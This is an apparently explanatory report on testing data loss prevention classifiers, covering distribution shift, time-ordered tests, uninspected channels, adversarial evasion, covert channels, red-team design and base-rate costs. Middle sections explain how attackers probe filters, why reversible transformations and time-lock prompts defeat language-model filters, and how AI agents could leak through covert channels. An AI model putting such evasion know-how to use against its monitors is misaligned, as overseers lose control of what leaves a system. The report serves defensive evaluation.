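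The labels can also cause part of a drop like this. Cisco's detector found 92.3% of the Social Security numbers in AI4Privacy under Hsu and Berlin's labels but 23.7% under the original labels, even though its output was the same. The original labels count many bare strings as Social Security numbers when nothing in the sentence identifies them as such. A firm that sees recall fall sharply on a new source should read some of the misses before blaming the classifier.

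Language is a more straightforward source of shift. On examples where both sets of labels agreed, Cisco's detector found 97% to 100% of three types of identifier in six European languages, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. In a similar test in the model card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a label immediately before each sensitive value, De Bourcy and colleagues found that the filter missed about 4% of personal data in English and between 18% and 29% in eleven other languages.

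The filter's miss rate in Portuguese was 24% on one synthetic test, but de Bourcy and colleagues measured 7% on a second, which used text in the style of the filter's main benchmark. Neither test resembles Brazilian payroll email closely enough to show which figure is closer to what the firm that opens an office in Brazil would see. The firm would have to label some of its own email to find out.

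Uppala reports much worse results for the same filter on other scripts and advises against using it for them. On a test of names in general text, F1 was about 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. I don't think this evidence supports the advice, because F1 was only 0.40 even in English. The test draws on encyclopedic text, and OpenAI designed the filter to mark the names of private people, so it may have been right to ignore many of the names. On de Bourcy and colleagues' synthetic personal data, recall was 86% in Arabic and 89% in Russian. This is worse than in English, which is a good reason to test the filter on other scripts, but it still found most of the personal data.

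### A case where the score held up

Some classifiers transfer well. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes TorchSight, an open-source tool that sorts documents into seven categories, such as medical, financial and safe. Its best version correctly classified 95.0% of 1,000 synthetic documents and 93.8% of 500 documents from public datasets.

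The second figure only partly tests the classifier on new material, because most of the 500 documents came from sources that had also supplied training examples. Accuracy was almost 97% on those sources and 82% on the one source that Dobrovolskyi had excluded from training, a collection of medical transcriptions. In all 18 errors on that collection, the classifier labeled a medical document as personal data, so a firm that blocks both categories would have missed none of the transcriptions. A change in source can therefore make a classifier's labels much less accurate without affecting its block-or-release decisions, so a firm should score the decision it plans to enforce.

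Training on local data can recover much of the lost accuracy. OpenAI's filter had an F1 of 0.55 on English financial documents in Uppala's tests. Another model reached 0.68 after training on 500 labelled examples from the same collection, and 0.86 after training on all of them. The comparison is biased towards the trained model, because Uppala accepted any overlap with the right text from it but required exact boundaries from the filter. Still, the trained model's own improvement is large, and many firms could label 500 examples. Such training helps only with kinds of content that the firm already knows about and has labelled.

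### Testing on later months

Shuffling the labelled items before splitting them puts old and new ones in both the training and test sets. The classifier then trains on some documents that are newer than the ones it is tested on, an advantage it never has in use.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much difference this makes for two well-known malware classifiers, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With shuffled data, the classifiers' F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. Training them on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from the next two years lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of near-copies, so a shuffled split puts a relative of almost every test app in the training set, even if the whole family first appeared in 2016. The monthly payroll spreadsheets in the earlier example have the same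 effect.

Later work confirms the pattern over a longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained classifiers on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to 2025. These are the results for LightGBM, which had the lowest miss rate in all three periods:

| Period of test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
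| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The miss rates in the last two rows are averages of results that varied enormously. As with the messy text, monitoring false alarms would not have revealed the problem, because they became rarer as the classifier got worse.

Decay isn't always this severe. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided a test set covering June 2023 to December 2024 into four periods, and three malware detectors lost between 1.7 and 4.3 points of F1 from the first period to the last. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even when they are retrained.

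None of these percentages should be applied to DLP, because malware authors change their programs to escape detection and payroll clerks do not change their spreadsheets for that reason. I expect DLP classifiers to decay more slowly on routine office documents and to fail suddenly when a new project or template arrives. This is a guess, because published tests of sensitive-document classifiers seldom order the items by date. Zainab and colleagues, for example, split their diplomatic cables into training and test sets at random, so a test cable may cover the same negotiations as a training cable from the following week. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* argues that anyone who makes a claim about future performance should train on earlier data and test on later data, and that a single snapshot cannot show drift however it is split.

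A time-ordered test can also mislead. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets that followed the earlier study's rules and covered the same years. Five classifiers scored consistently higher on one than on the other. The datasets differed in which app markets they drew on, how many antivirus programs had to agree before an app counted as malware, and which date they assigned to each app. The team also warns of "temporal luck", where a particular cut-off date happens to give a flattering result.

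A DLP test should order messages by when they were sent, not by the date on the attached file, because an employee may send a five-year-old contract tomorrow. Chow and colleagues found a similar problem with malware, where an app's creation date is a poor guide to when users encounter it because old malware keeps circulating.

### Content and channels the classifier never sees

All of these error rates describe only text that a detector received. If a share *u* of sensitive items leaves without inspection, and the classifier misses a share *m* of the rest, the total share that gets out is *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*. With *u* at 10% and *m* at 3%, the total is 12.7%. A classifier that misses only 1% would reduce it to 10.9%. The firm would therefore gain more from closing the gaps in coverage than from buying a new model.

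Encrypted files are the clearest gap, and they are probably more common among sensitive items than among others, since many firms tell staff to password-protect payroll files before sending them. If 2% of all attachments are encrypted, the share among sensitive attachments could be several times higher.

Images such as scanned contracts and photographs of whiteboards depend on text recognition, which adds errors, as the *LeakageBench* results for Amazon's service showed. The software cannot open some other file formats. TorchSight supports about 50 formats, which cover office documents, emails and code, but an engineering firm would need to check whether any product it buys supports its design files.

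A classifier may read only part of a file. TorchSight cuts text files off after 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, so its model would not see a salary table on page five. The BERT classifier that Zainab and colleagues tested had a limit of 256 tokens, so it read only part of at least half of the sensitive cables. It did well anyway, presumably because the opening of a cable reveals a lot about the rest, but the opening of a contract may reveal very little about its pricing schedule. If a system records a partly read file as "inspected, released", the owner can't tell from that record that some of the file went unchecked.

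The system does not cover personal devices. If an employee photographs a screen with their own phone, the photograph does not pass through anything the firm controls.

Text pasted into AI tools combines several of these problems. It travels through a browser, so a mail gateway does not receive it. The firm can install inspection software in the browser or on the laptop, or provide an approved AI tool with a filter in front of it, but neither covers a chatbot on a personal phone. If the firm blocks a chatbot's website, employees may enter the same text on their phones instead, where the firm can no longer count it.

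When a filter does receive the prompt, the text differs from the documents in most test sets. Employees paste fragments, such as a column of numbers without its heading, the label that helps detectors most. The context may also come earlier in the conversation. De Bourcy and colleagues tested chats in which the user announces that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. The filter's recall fell as the distance between the two grew. A filter that inspects each prompt separately would not have the announcement when it checked the number.

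The Cisco test is more relevant to this channel than most because it used real chatbot conversations, but only to set the false-alarm rate. The miss rates came from synthetic benchmarks. Hsu and Berlin advise further evaluation and recalibration for other traffic.

### Checks a firm can run

One way a firm can check for distribution shift before relying on a classifier is to hold out whole departments. The team trains the classifier and sets its threshold without any documents from, say, the legal department, then measures its errors on legal documents. It repeats this for each department. Suppose a shuffled test gives a miss rate of 3%, while the held-out departments give 4%, 6% and 25%. The firm then has a rough idea of what to expect from a newly acquired subsidiary, and has reason to investigate the 25%. The same method works for projects and languages. Each department needs enough sensitive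 items for a meaningful confidence bound, which small departments may not have.

A firm that cannot retrain a ready-made detector has less to hold out, but it can still choose the threshold on data from some departments and test that threshold on data from the others.

The team should also test the classifier on messages sent after the ones it was trained on. It might train on messages from January to June, then report results for July, August and September separately, since an average would hide a decline. It should repeat the test with other cut-off dates in case the result depends on the months chosen. If the miss rate climbs steadily, the team can use the rate of increase to make a first estimate of how often the firm will need to retrain the classifier.

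The Hart study's check on unrelated material takes the least work. The team collects a few thousand texts that have nothing to do with the firm, such as news stories, newsletters, recipes and encyclopedia articles, and counts how many the classifier flags. Nobody has to label them, because none contains the firm's secrets. The texts must not overlap with the training data, and ideally they should come from a different kind of source. Hart and colleagues used Wikipedia in training and also tested their classifier on Reuters news and a general collection of American English.

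To measure the unscannable share, the firm needs its software to log why it could not fully read an item: encryption, an unsupported format, no text found, a file over the size limit, or a scan cut off partway through. The log should also record whether the software then released the item. For channels that bypass the software, the firm needs other sources, such as network records of visits to webmail and AI sites or an anonymous staff survey. These sources give only a lower limit, but even a rough figure for *u* is better than treating it as zero.

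Finally, someone has to read messages that the classifier released, since missed messages don't trigger alerts. A random sample is inefficient. If 1 in 100 outgoing messages is sensitive and the classifier misses 3% of those, only about 1 in 3,300 released messages is a miss, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 will most likely find none. The reviewer should instead oversample messages from new projects, messages in less common languages and messages that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results by each group's real share of traffic. Some messages should still come from the rest of the traffic, which may contain misses nobody expected. If the firm launches the classifier, it can use the same sampling plan for monitoring.

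## Testing against people who try to get data out

Reading a sample of released messages shows what the classifier misses in ordinary work. The miss rate from that sample depends on how often each kind of item appears in the mail, but someone trying to get data out chooses what to send. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 2% of sensitive items overall but 15% of design documents, so each design document a departing engineer sends unaltered has a 15% chance of getting through. If the engineer alters the documents or uses another route, a test on ordinary mail is very little help in predicting the outcome.

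### Fifty attempts at one file

Suppose an attacker prepares many versions of a file, and each has a 1.6% chance of getting through, the average miss rate in the Hart study. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty gets through is 1 − 0.984^50, or about 55%. The chance reaches 50% after 43 attempts and 95% after 186. To keep the chance of a leak in fifty attempts down to 5%, the firm would need a miss rate of about 0.1% per attempt. To support that figure, it would have to test roughly 3,000 sensitive items without a miss.

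Independence is a strong assumption, and the true chance of success over many attempts can be higher or lower than it implies. A classifier with fixed settings normally gives the same file the same score every time, so resending an unchanged file gains nothing, and close variants tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, every version of 1.6% of files gets through and all other files are always blocked. Fifty attempts at one file then have a 1.6% chance of success, the same as one attempt.

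Feedback, by contrast, raises the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who can tell which versions the system blocked can drop the changes that made no difference and build on the ones that helped. Suppose the attacker learns enough from each block to raise the next attempt's chance by a tenth of a percentage point, so that the fiftieth attempt has a 6.5% chance. The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts then rises from 55% to about 87%.

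The 1.6% is the weakest part of the calculation, because Hart and colleagues measured it on documents that nobody had disguised. The rate for disguised documents could be several times higher. The 55% therefore illustrates how quickly small chances add up, but a firm shouldn't quote it as a forecast.

### What an attacker learns from blocks and releases

Most methods for training classifiers assume that the classifier does not affect the data. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, dropped that assumption. They modelled classification as a game in which an adversary loses utility for each feature of an item that it changes, and gains utility if the classifier then lets the item through. Their example was spam. Early filters worked well until spammers learned to fool them. Filter makers then responded, and spammers found new tricks. In ordinary distribution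 shift, the data changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A firm that retrains on last month's traffic will cope with a new project's vocabulary, but against an opponent it will always be responding to tactics that have already been used.

In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiments, a filter that anticipated the adversary's best move could greatly outperform a standard one. The result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary knows all of the original filter's parameters. Dalvi and colleagues accept that players are unlikely to know this much in practice but may be able to make rough guesses. The analysis also mostly covers only one move by each player.

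*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) replaced the all-knowing adversary with one that learns by testing the classifier. The adversary starts with one item that the classifier blocks and one that it releases. It can submit more items, but learns only whether each is blocked. The adversary wants a version that gets through and serves its purpose almost as well as the best version that would.

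Lowd and Meek proved that an adversary can find such a version for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature, as Hart's baseline did. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, so the task stays manageable. When each feature is simply present or absent and every change costs the same, the adversary needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek also proved that working out whether a given feature matters at all can be computationally intractable, but the adversary can evade the classifier without knowing this. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to a wider family of classifiers, in which either the blocked or the released items form a region with no dents or holes.

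These proofs assume that the adversary can submit any combination of features, with no penalty per query and no risk of getting caught. A real sender has to turn the chosen features back into a document that the recipient can use. "Polynomially many" queries could also mean thousands of messages, which a mail gateway's owner might well notice. Some classifiers also resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier that lets through only two specific items, so an adversary who has one can find the other only by luck or brute force, but no firm could use a mail filter that strict. Both sets of theorems generally don't apply to large neural networks, including language-model judges, so they don't establish how many queries an attacker would need against one.

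### Covert channels

All of this concerns items that the classifier inspects. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a harder case. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
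- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, whose amounts could encode information.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

Noise does not close a covert channel. Lampson pointed out that if the sender has any effect on what the receiver observes, however small, a suitable code can get information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

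Lampson argued that confinement was possible in principle, though people sometimes cite his note as proof that it is impossible. The customer needs a trustworthy supervisor (roughly, the operating system) and control over everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Someone has to list those channels first, and Lampson doubted that anyone had a rigorous way to do so in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he assumed that his six examples covered the full range. The analysis fits malware and AI agents best because they are programs, whereas an employee can also remember data.

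Lampson suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry as a cheaper option for a customer who can accept some leakage. This protects bulk data well but does little to protect short secrets such as passwords. A nine-digit Social Security number takes about 30 bits, so the payroll clerk's 300 numbers come to 9,000 bits. A channel limited to one bit per second would carry them in two and a half hours, but it would need about 250 years to carry a gigabyte of engineering drawings.

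In the earlier formula for the total share of sensitive items that get out, items leaked through covert channels count toward *u*, the share that leaves without inspection. The firm can't easily measure this part of *u* because, as Lampson noted, such leaks generally leave no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly gives the customer wrong outputs to complain about.

### How much a filter can tell from the text

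Two more recent results concern the text itself. Both are about filters for language models, so applying them to DLP takes an extra step.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) proves that no filter can, in general, block forbidden meanings if the model can follow instructions to transform text and the user knows how to reverse the transformation. An encrypted secret is still the secret to anyone who can decrypt it, so the filter would also have to block every reversibly transformed version of the forbidden content. The paper makes a separate argument from Rice's theorem, a classic result about questions that no algorithm can answer for every program. It notes that this argument does not fully capture real systems, where texts have a limited length, but the proof about reversible transformations covers that case.

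Like the model and its user, the insider and an outside accomplice can agree on a disguise beforehand. Spammers can't do this with their customers, who have to understand the advertisement as it arrives, so every disguise makes the message less effective. This is one reason to expect that a determined insider could be harder to filter than a spammer, and that experience with spam filters would lead us to overestimate how well a data loss prevention classifier works.

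The firm could respond to the proof by blocking anything the software can't make sense of, but this is only a partial defense. It works against a disguise that looks like gibberish, though it causes some false blocks. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) constructed language models, and harmful prompts for them, that defeat this defense. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. The prompts use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, more than the filter can do but within what the model can do. Blocking gibberish wouldn't stop these prompts because they look like ordinary ones to the filter.

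In a variation, the sender and the model share a secret key. Ball and colleagues can then drop the condition about speed, and the result covers any filter that runs in polynomial time. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. This version looks most like an insider with an accomplice, who takes the model's place.

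Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. Their proofs show that undetectable messages can exist, which rules out a guarantee that covers every hostile input in the settings they study. They don't estimate how many real insiders could produce such a message, or how often much simpler attempts succeed, such as a salesperson trying to send out a customer list.

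The proofs also require innocent traffic to be varied enough to hide a disguised message. Free-form email easily meets that condition, but a form with a few permitted values would not. Lampson made a similar point about bills, which can carry only a few bits or tens of bits if the customer restricts their format enough. The limits on filtering therefore apply most strongly to free text, which firms buy classifiers to judge. They don't apply in the same way to access rules, which decide who may send data where.

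### Tests on rewritten documents

Published DLP experiments are less extensive than the theory. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) tested document fingerprinting on rewritten text. Ordinary fingerprinting stores a code for each short run of consecutive words, so changing one word changes the code for every run that contains it. The extended version allows gaps in the runs, ignores the order of their words, and discards any run that also appears in a harmless document.

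Both methods were perfect on exact copies, near copies and copied extracts. The table gives each method's best area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the harder tests. AUC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen confidential item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Test | Ordinary fingerprinting | Extended fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts in which software replaced some words with synonyms | 0.991 | 0.9999 |
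| Passages that people rewrote | 0.923 | 0.986 |
| Extracts from confidential documents that the system had never seen | 0.842 | 0.963 |

The extended method is clearly better, and the contrast between software and human rewriting is useful to know about. A firm that tested only with automatic synonyms might conclude that ordinary fingerprinting handles paraphrase almost perfectly. (The two tests also used different texts, so rewriting may not explain the whole difference.)

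AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a firm has to pick one, probably with very few false blocks, and two systems with the same AUC can have quite different miss rates at that threshold. The scores also probably overstate performance somewhat, because Shapira and colleagues tried about 3,000 combinations of settings on each test and reported the most interesting ones. The best settings differed from test to test, and a firm has to choose its settings before it knows what an attacker will do. On the human rewrites, ordinary fingerprinting scored 0.923 with runs of two words and only 0.776 with runs of four.

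The rewriting was done by online workers, who weren't attackers either. Another research team had hired them to paraphrase passages from old books for a plagiarism study, and they had no detector to beat and no feedback. The test therefore measures how well fingerprinting survives paraphrase, and someone trying to defeat it would presumably do better.

*Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2017) reports Norwegian military research on data guards, which check the security label on each document before it leaves a protected network. The researchers found that engineers can build the guard itself to a high level of assurance, but that it is hard to be equally sure the labels are correct. A guard that works perfectly will still release a secret document that has the wrong label. Guards therefore also search the content for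 listed words, and the researchers investigated classifiers that learn such words from examples. They warn that naive versions of these classifiers "are vulnerable to manipulation attacks".

They responded by giving the classifier a record of which documents come into a controlled environment, which it uses when judging what goes out. In an earlier study by much the same team, *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments*, this improved the detection of wrongly classified documents after complex changes to their content. The idea is promising because someone who rewrites a document controls its wording but may not control the record of what they read beforehand. However, this is an improvement in average detection, and the study's tests of transformed text did not include someone who adapts to get past the system.

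Tests with adaptive attackers are more common for language-model defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### An insider case with DLP in place

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, describes a DLP system that monitored and logged certain transfers to and from Google's network. Ding's job gave him access to confidential material about the data centres where Google trains AI models. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors said he changed the form of the content first, which helped him "evade immediate detection".

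Google detected another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier uploads. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. The company then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began.

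A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) cites trial evidence that he took more than two thousand pages. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding received a 12-month prison sentence, and by October the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

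The case is good evidence that an insider can move a large amount of material past a DLP system for a year, even at a company with excellent engineers. It is much weaker evidence about classifiers, because prosecutors described a system that monitored and logged transfers rather than one that scores content and blocks it. Nobody can derive a classifier's miss rate from the case. Court cases are also a biased sample, since they include only people who were caught.

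Google could reconstruct the uploads from its logs once it had a reason to look, although the logs could not stop them. Lampson's customer could not expect to reconstruct a leak afterward.

### What a filter still costs an attacker

There is still a strong case for having a classifier. Many leaks are accidental, and the miss rate on ordinary mail is the right measure for those. A classifier with a 1.6% miss rate stops more than 98% of accidental leaks on the channels it covers.

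A filter can also deter people who do intend harm. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues analysed, the adversary leaves an item alone when getting it through isn't worth the trouble of disguising it. Many insiders are opportunists, and if the easy route fails, some will give up and others will take a slower route that leaves more evidence.

The chance of detection may matter more than the effort. The calculation for fifty attempts assumed that failed attempts had no consequences. Suppose instead that each blocked attempt has some chance of starting an investigation that stops the attacker. With the same 1.6% chance per attempt, the results are:

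| Chance that a blocked attempt stops the attacker | Chance of success within fifty attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 8% |

So a firm can cut an attacker's chances by more than half without improving the classifier, if someone follows up at least one in twenty blocked attempts. This works only if the attacker has to experiment on the firm's own system. An attacker who can buy the same product, or download it if it is open source, may be able to practise where the firm can't see. The calculation also changes for malware and AI agents, because their operators can make extra attempts with very little effort and may be out of reach of punishment.

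The deterrent effect is plausible, but whether it works on particular attackers is an empirical question, so a firm that wants to rely on it should measure it.

### What a sound test specifies

A claim that a classifier "withstood a red team" (a group that plays the attacker) means little without the conditions. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, discuss how the limits on an adversary depend on the application, so each firm has to write down its own. For the payroll clerk's firm, a specification might look like this:

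| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Testers know the product and the written policy, but not the threshold or the training examples |
| Attempts | Up to fifty messages each through the live gateway |
| Feedback | Testers see whether the gateway blocked a message, but not its score |
| Time | Five working days, with ordinary office software and an AI assistant |
| Stopping rule | A tester stops after the first success, when security staff identify them, or when either limit runs out |

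Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see everything inside a model, attackers who see its scores and attackers who see only its final output. An employee would normally be in the last group, but a firm should be slow to rely on secrecy, since administrators change jobs and vendors publish documentation. It is safer to test the classifier twice, once with testers who know only what an employee realistically would and once with testers who know everything about it. If the classifier passes only the first test, the firm's protection depends on keeping the settings secret.

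Explaining why something was blocked helps an engineer who pasted an access key into an error report to remove it and carry on, but it also helps an attacker. The test should use whatever notices the firm plans to show its staff, because testing with silent blocking will make the system look more secure than it is in use.

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. A firm usually needs to know both. It is useful to learn that nobody succeeded in fifty attempts, or that everyone succeeded but took three days on average. The second result may be good enough for data that loses its value in a week. The specification should therefore state the limits on time and attempts, and the report should include how long each success took and how many testers the security staff noticed. The staff who handle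 alerts shouldn't know the dates of the test.

The firm has to fix the stopping rule before testing starts, for the same reason it fixes the threshold before a final test. Otherwise, organisers can stop before any data gets out if they want a pass, or continue until some does if they want a bigger budget.

The specification should also define success, for example as an outside recipient recovering at least 30 of the 300 salary records. Data disguised so that the recipient can't recover it doesn't count as a leak. The classifier must run at the threshold the firm intends to use, since a classifier that blocks everything would stop every tester. All the files should contain invented data, so that a tester who succeeds doesn't cause a real leak.

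The sample size is the number of testers, not the number of messages, because one person's fifty attempts are closely related. If 20 testers work independently and none succeeds, the result supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than about 14% of attackers with similar skill would succeed under the same conditions. A thousand blocked messages from those 20 people would not lower that bound. A single success refutes a claim that the classifier stops every attempt.

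If testers get through, the firm will want to repair the weakness and test again. As with Beskorovainyi's seven test sets, the successful attempts become development data once the developers have seen them. Replaying them shows whether the repair stops those attacks, but testing whether the classifier can resist new ones requires new testers who know about the repair and also get fifty attempts to get around it.

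## Counting and pricing missed leaks and false blocks

The firm now has a miss rate and a false-block rate for ordinary mail, and some idea of how a determined sender would get around the classifier. To work out how many reviewers to hire and how many customers will be left waiting for a held email, it also needs the base rate, the share of all inspected items that really are sensitive.

### One day's mail

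Suppose a large company sends 1,000,000 items a day through its DLP system, and 1,000 of them are sensitive, a base rate of 0.1%. Its classifier misses 1.6% of sensitive items and blocks 0.46% of harmless ones, the average error rates from the Hart study. Each day it misses 16 sensitive items and correctly blocks the other 984. It also blocks about 4,595 of the 999,000 harmless items, so about 82% of its 5,579 blocks are false.

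The classifier is right more than 98% of the time on both kinds of content, and most of its alarms are still wrong, because harmless items outnumber sensitive ones by 999 to 1. Hart and colleagues assumed that a quarter of traffic is secret, and the same classifier looks very different under that assumption:

| Share of items that are sensitive | Misses | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of alarms that are false |
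|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the Hart study's assumption) | 4,000 | 246,000 | 3,450 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 160 | 9,840 | 4,554 | 32% |
| 0.1% (the example) | 16 | 984 | 4,595 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 98 | 4,600 | 98% |

A quarter might be realistic for one server full of design documents, but it seems implausible for a whole company's outgoing mail. The estimate of 4,595 false blocks a day may be too high, because the 0.46% rate excludes unrelated text, which the Hart classifier almost never blocked. If half of the harmless mail is unrelated to the company's business, the classifier would make about 2,300 false blocks a day, and 70% of its alarms would be false.

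*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that detects break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records makes a third of its alarms false. At one per 1,000, about 98% are false. Catching more intrusions hardly changes this. In the mail example, 82% of the classifier's alarms would still be false even if it missed no leaks, and the company would have to cut the false-block rate to about 0.1%, the same as the base rate, before half of the alarms were correct. Axelsson's inputs were assumptions, but *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research,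 still lists low base rates as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

The same arithmetic makes the classifier's decisions to release look better than they are. Only 16 of the 994,421 items it releases are sensitive, so a vendor could truthfully say that 99.998% of released mail is harmless. That figure would still be 99.9% if the classifier released everything.

### Finding the base rate

Few firms know their base rate, and counting flagged items is a bad way to estimate it. The classifier in the example flags 0.56% of items, more than five times the base rate. A firm that knows its error rates can correct for this. If the classifier flags a share *a* of all items, with miss rate *m* and false-block rate *f*, the base rate is (*a* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*), which is 0.1% in the example. The correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the true false-block rate is 0.46% but the firm believes it is 0.50%,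 it will estimate a base rate of about 0.06%.

Labelling a random sample is more reliable but slow. Ten thousand randomly chosen items would contain about ten sensitive ones, enough to place the base rate between roughly 0.05% and 0.2%. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that cost measures for intrusion detectors may need an estimate of the base rate of unknown attacks. That rate is even harder to estimate because people can't label attacks they haven't noticed. A DLP owner has the same difficulty with deliberately disguised files.

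The base rate also differs between channels. Cyberhaven, which sells DLP software, estimates that roughly 11% of what employees paste into chatbots is sensitive, according to the news outlet KQ2. At that rate, fewer than 4% of the example classifier's alarms would be false. If the 11% is simply the share that Cyberhaven's software flagged, it includes false alarms. Still, chatbot prompts plausibly contain a much larger share of sensitive material than email does, since people paste in the document they are working on. The firm should do the calculation separately for each channel.

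### The cost of a false block

Reviewers don't know in advance which alarms are false, so they have to look at all of them. At five minutes each, 5,579 alarms a day take about 465 hours to review, or 58 people reading for eight hours without a break.

Review is only part of the cost. The sender has to find out what happened and chase the message, and the recipient waits. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a competing DLP product, warns customers that false positives can reduce the productivity of both employees and administrators. Occasionally the delay does serious damage, for example when a tender arrives after the deadline. Here is one way to price an average false block, with invented but reasonable figures:

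- Five minutes of a reviewer's time, at $60 an hour, costs $5.
- Five minutes of the sender's time costs another $5.
- If one false block in 100,000 loses the firm a $1 million contract, that adds $10.

The total is $20. The third item makes up half of it and is the hardest for the firm to measure. At 4,595 false blocks a day, such a loss would happen about once a month, and the customer might never say why it went elsewhere.

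False blocks then cost about $92,000 a day, or $93 for each of the 984 correct blocks. If stopping a leak is worth more than $93 on average, the classifier is worth its cost even though most of its alarms are false. The 82% alone is therefore not a reason to reject it.

A correct block prevents a leak only if the recipient isn't entitled to the message. If half of the sensitive messages are going to people who are entitled to them, as the payroll clerk's accountant may be, only 492 of the 5,579 alarms, about 9%, prevent a leak. The other 492 correct blocks cost the firm about as much as false blocks, even though the classifier labeled the content correctly.

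### Where to put the threshold

The two prices lead to a rule for setting the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an item is sensitive, *C* the cost of a false block and *L* the loss from a leak. Releasing the item has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

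With *C* at $20 and *L* at $50,000, the threshold is 20/50,020, or about 0.04%. The firm should block any item with more than about one chance in 2,500 of being sensitive, and so accept up to 2,500 false blocks to stop one more leak.

That threshold is below the base rate of 0.1%, so without a classifier, a company that followed the rule would have to block every message it sends. The $50,000 figure is probably too high. It implies that the company was losing $50 million a day before it installed any DLP, which no company could survive for long. A bad leak may cost $50,000, but the rule should use the average cost across everything the company counts as sensitive, including the many messages that are sent to the wrong person and deleted. If the average is $500, the threshold rises to 3.8%.

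The table shows how much this matters by comparing the tested threshold with the one from the rule and with one that cuts false blocks by 90%. It assumes that the scores for sensitive and harmless items follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the tested error rates, though real scores are rarely this tidy.

| Threshold | False blocks a day | Misses a day | Review hours a day | Daily cost of errors, *L* = $50,000 | Daily cost of errors, *L* = $500 |
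|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower: block above 0.04% | 14,600 | 5 | 1,300 | $550,000 | $290,000 |
| As tested | 4,595 | 16 | 465 | $890,000 | $100,000 |
| Higher | 460 | 76 | 115 | $3.8 million | $47,000 |

The lowest threshold is the cheapest of the three if a leak costs $50,000, but the most expensive if it costs $500. Few firms could say with confidence which figure is closer to their average cost per leak, but they can narrow it down by type of data. With *C* still at $20, blocking is justified at a probability of 0.002% for a design document worth $1 million, but only at 17% for an internal phone list worth $100. A single threshold will therefore be wrong for most data.

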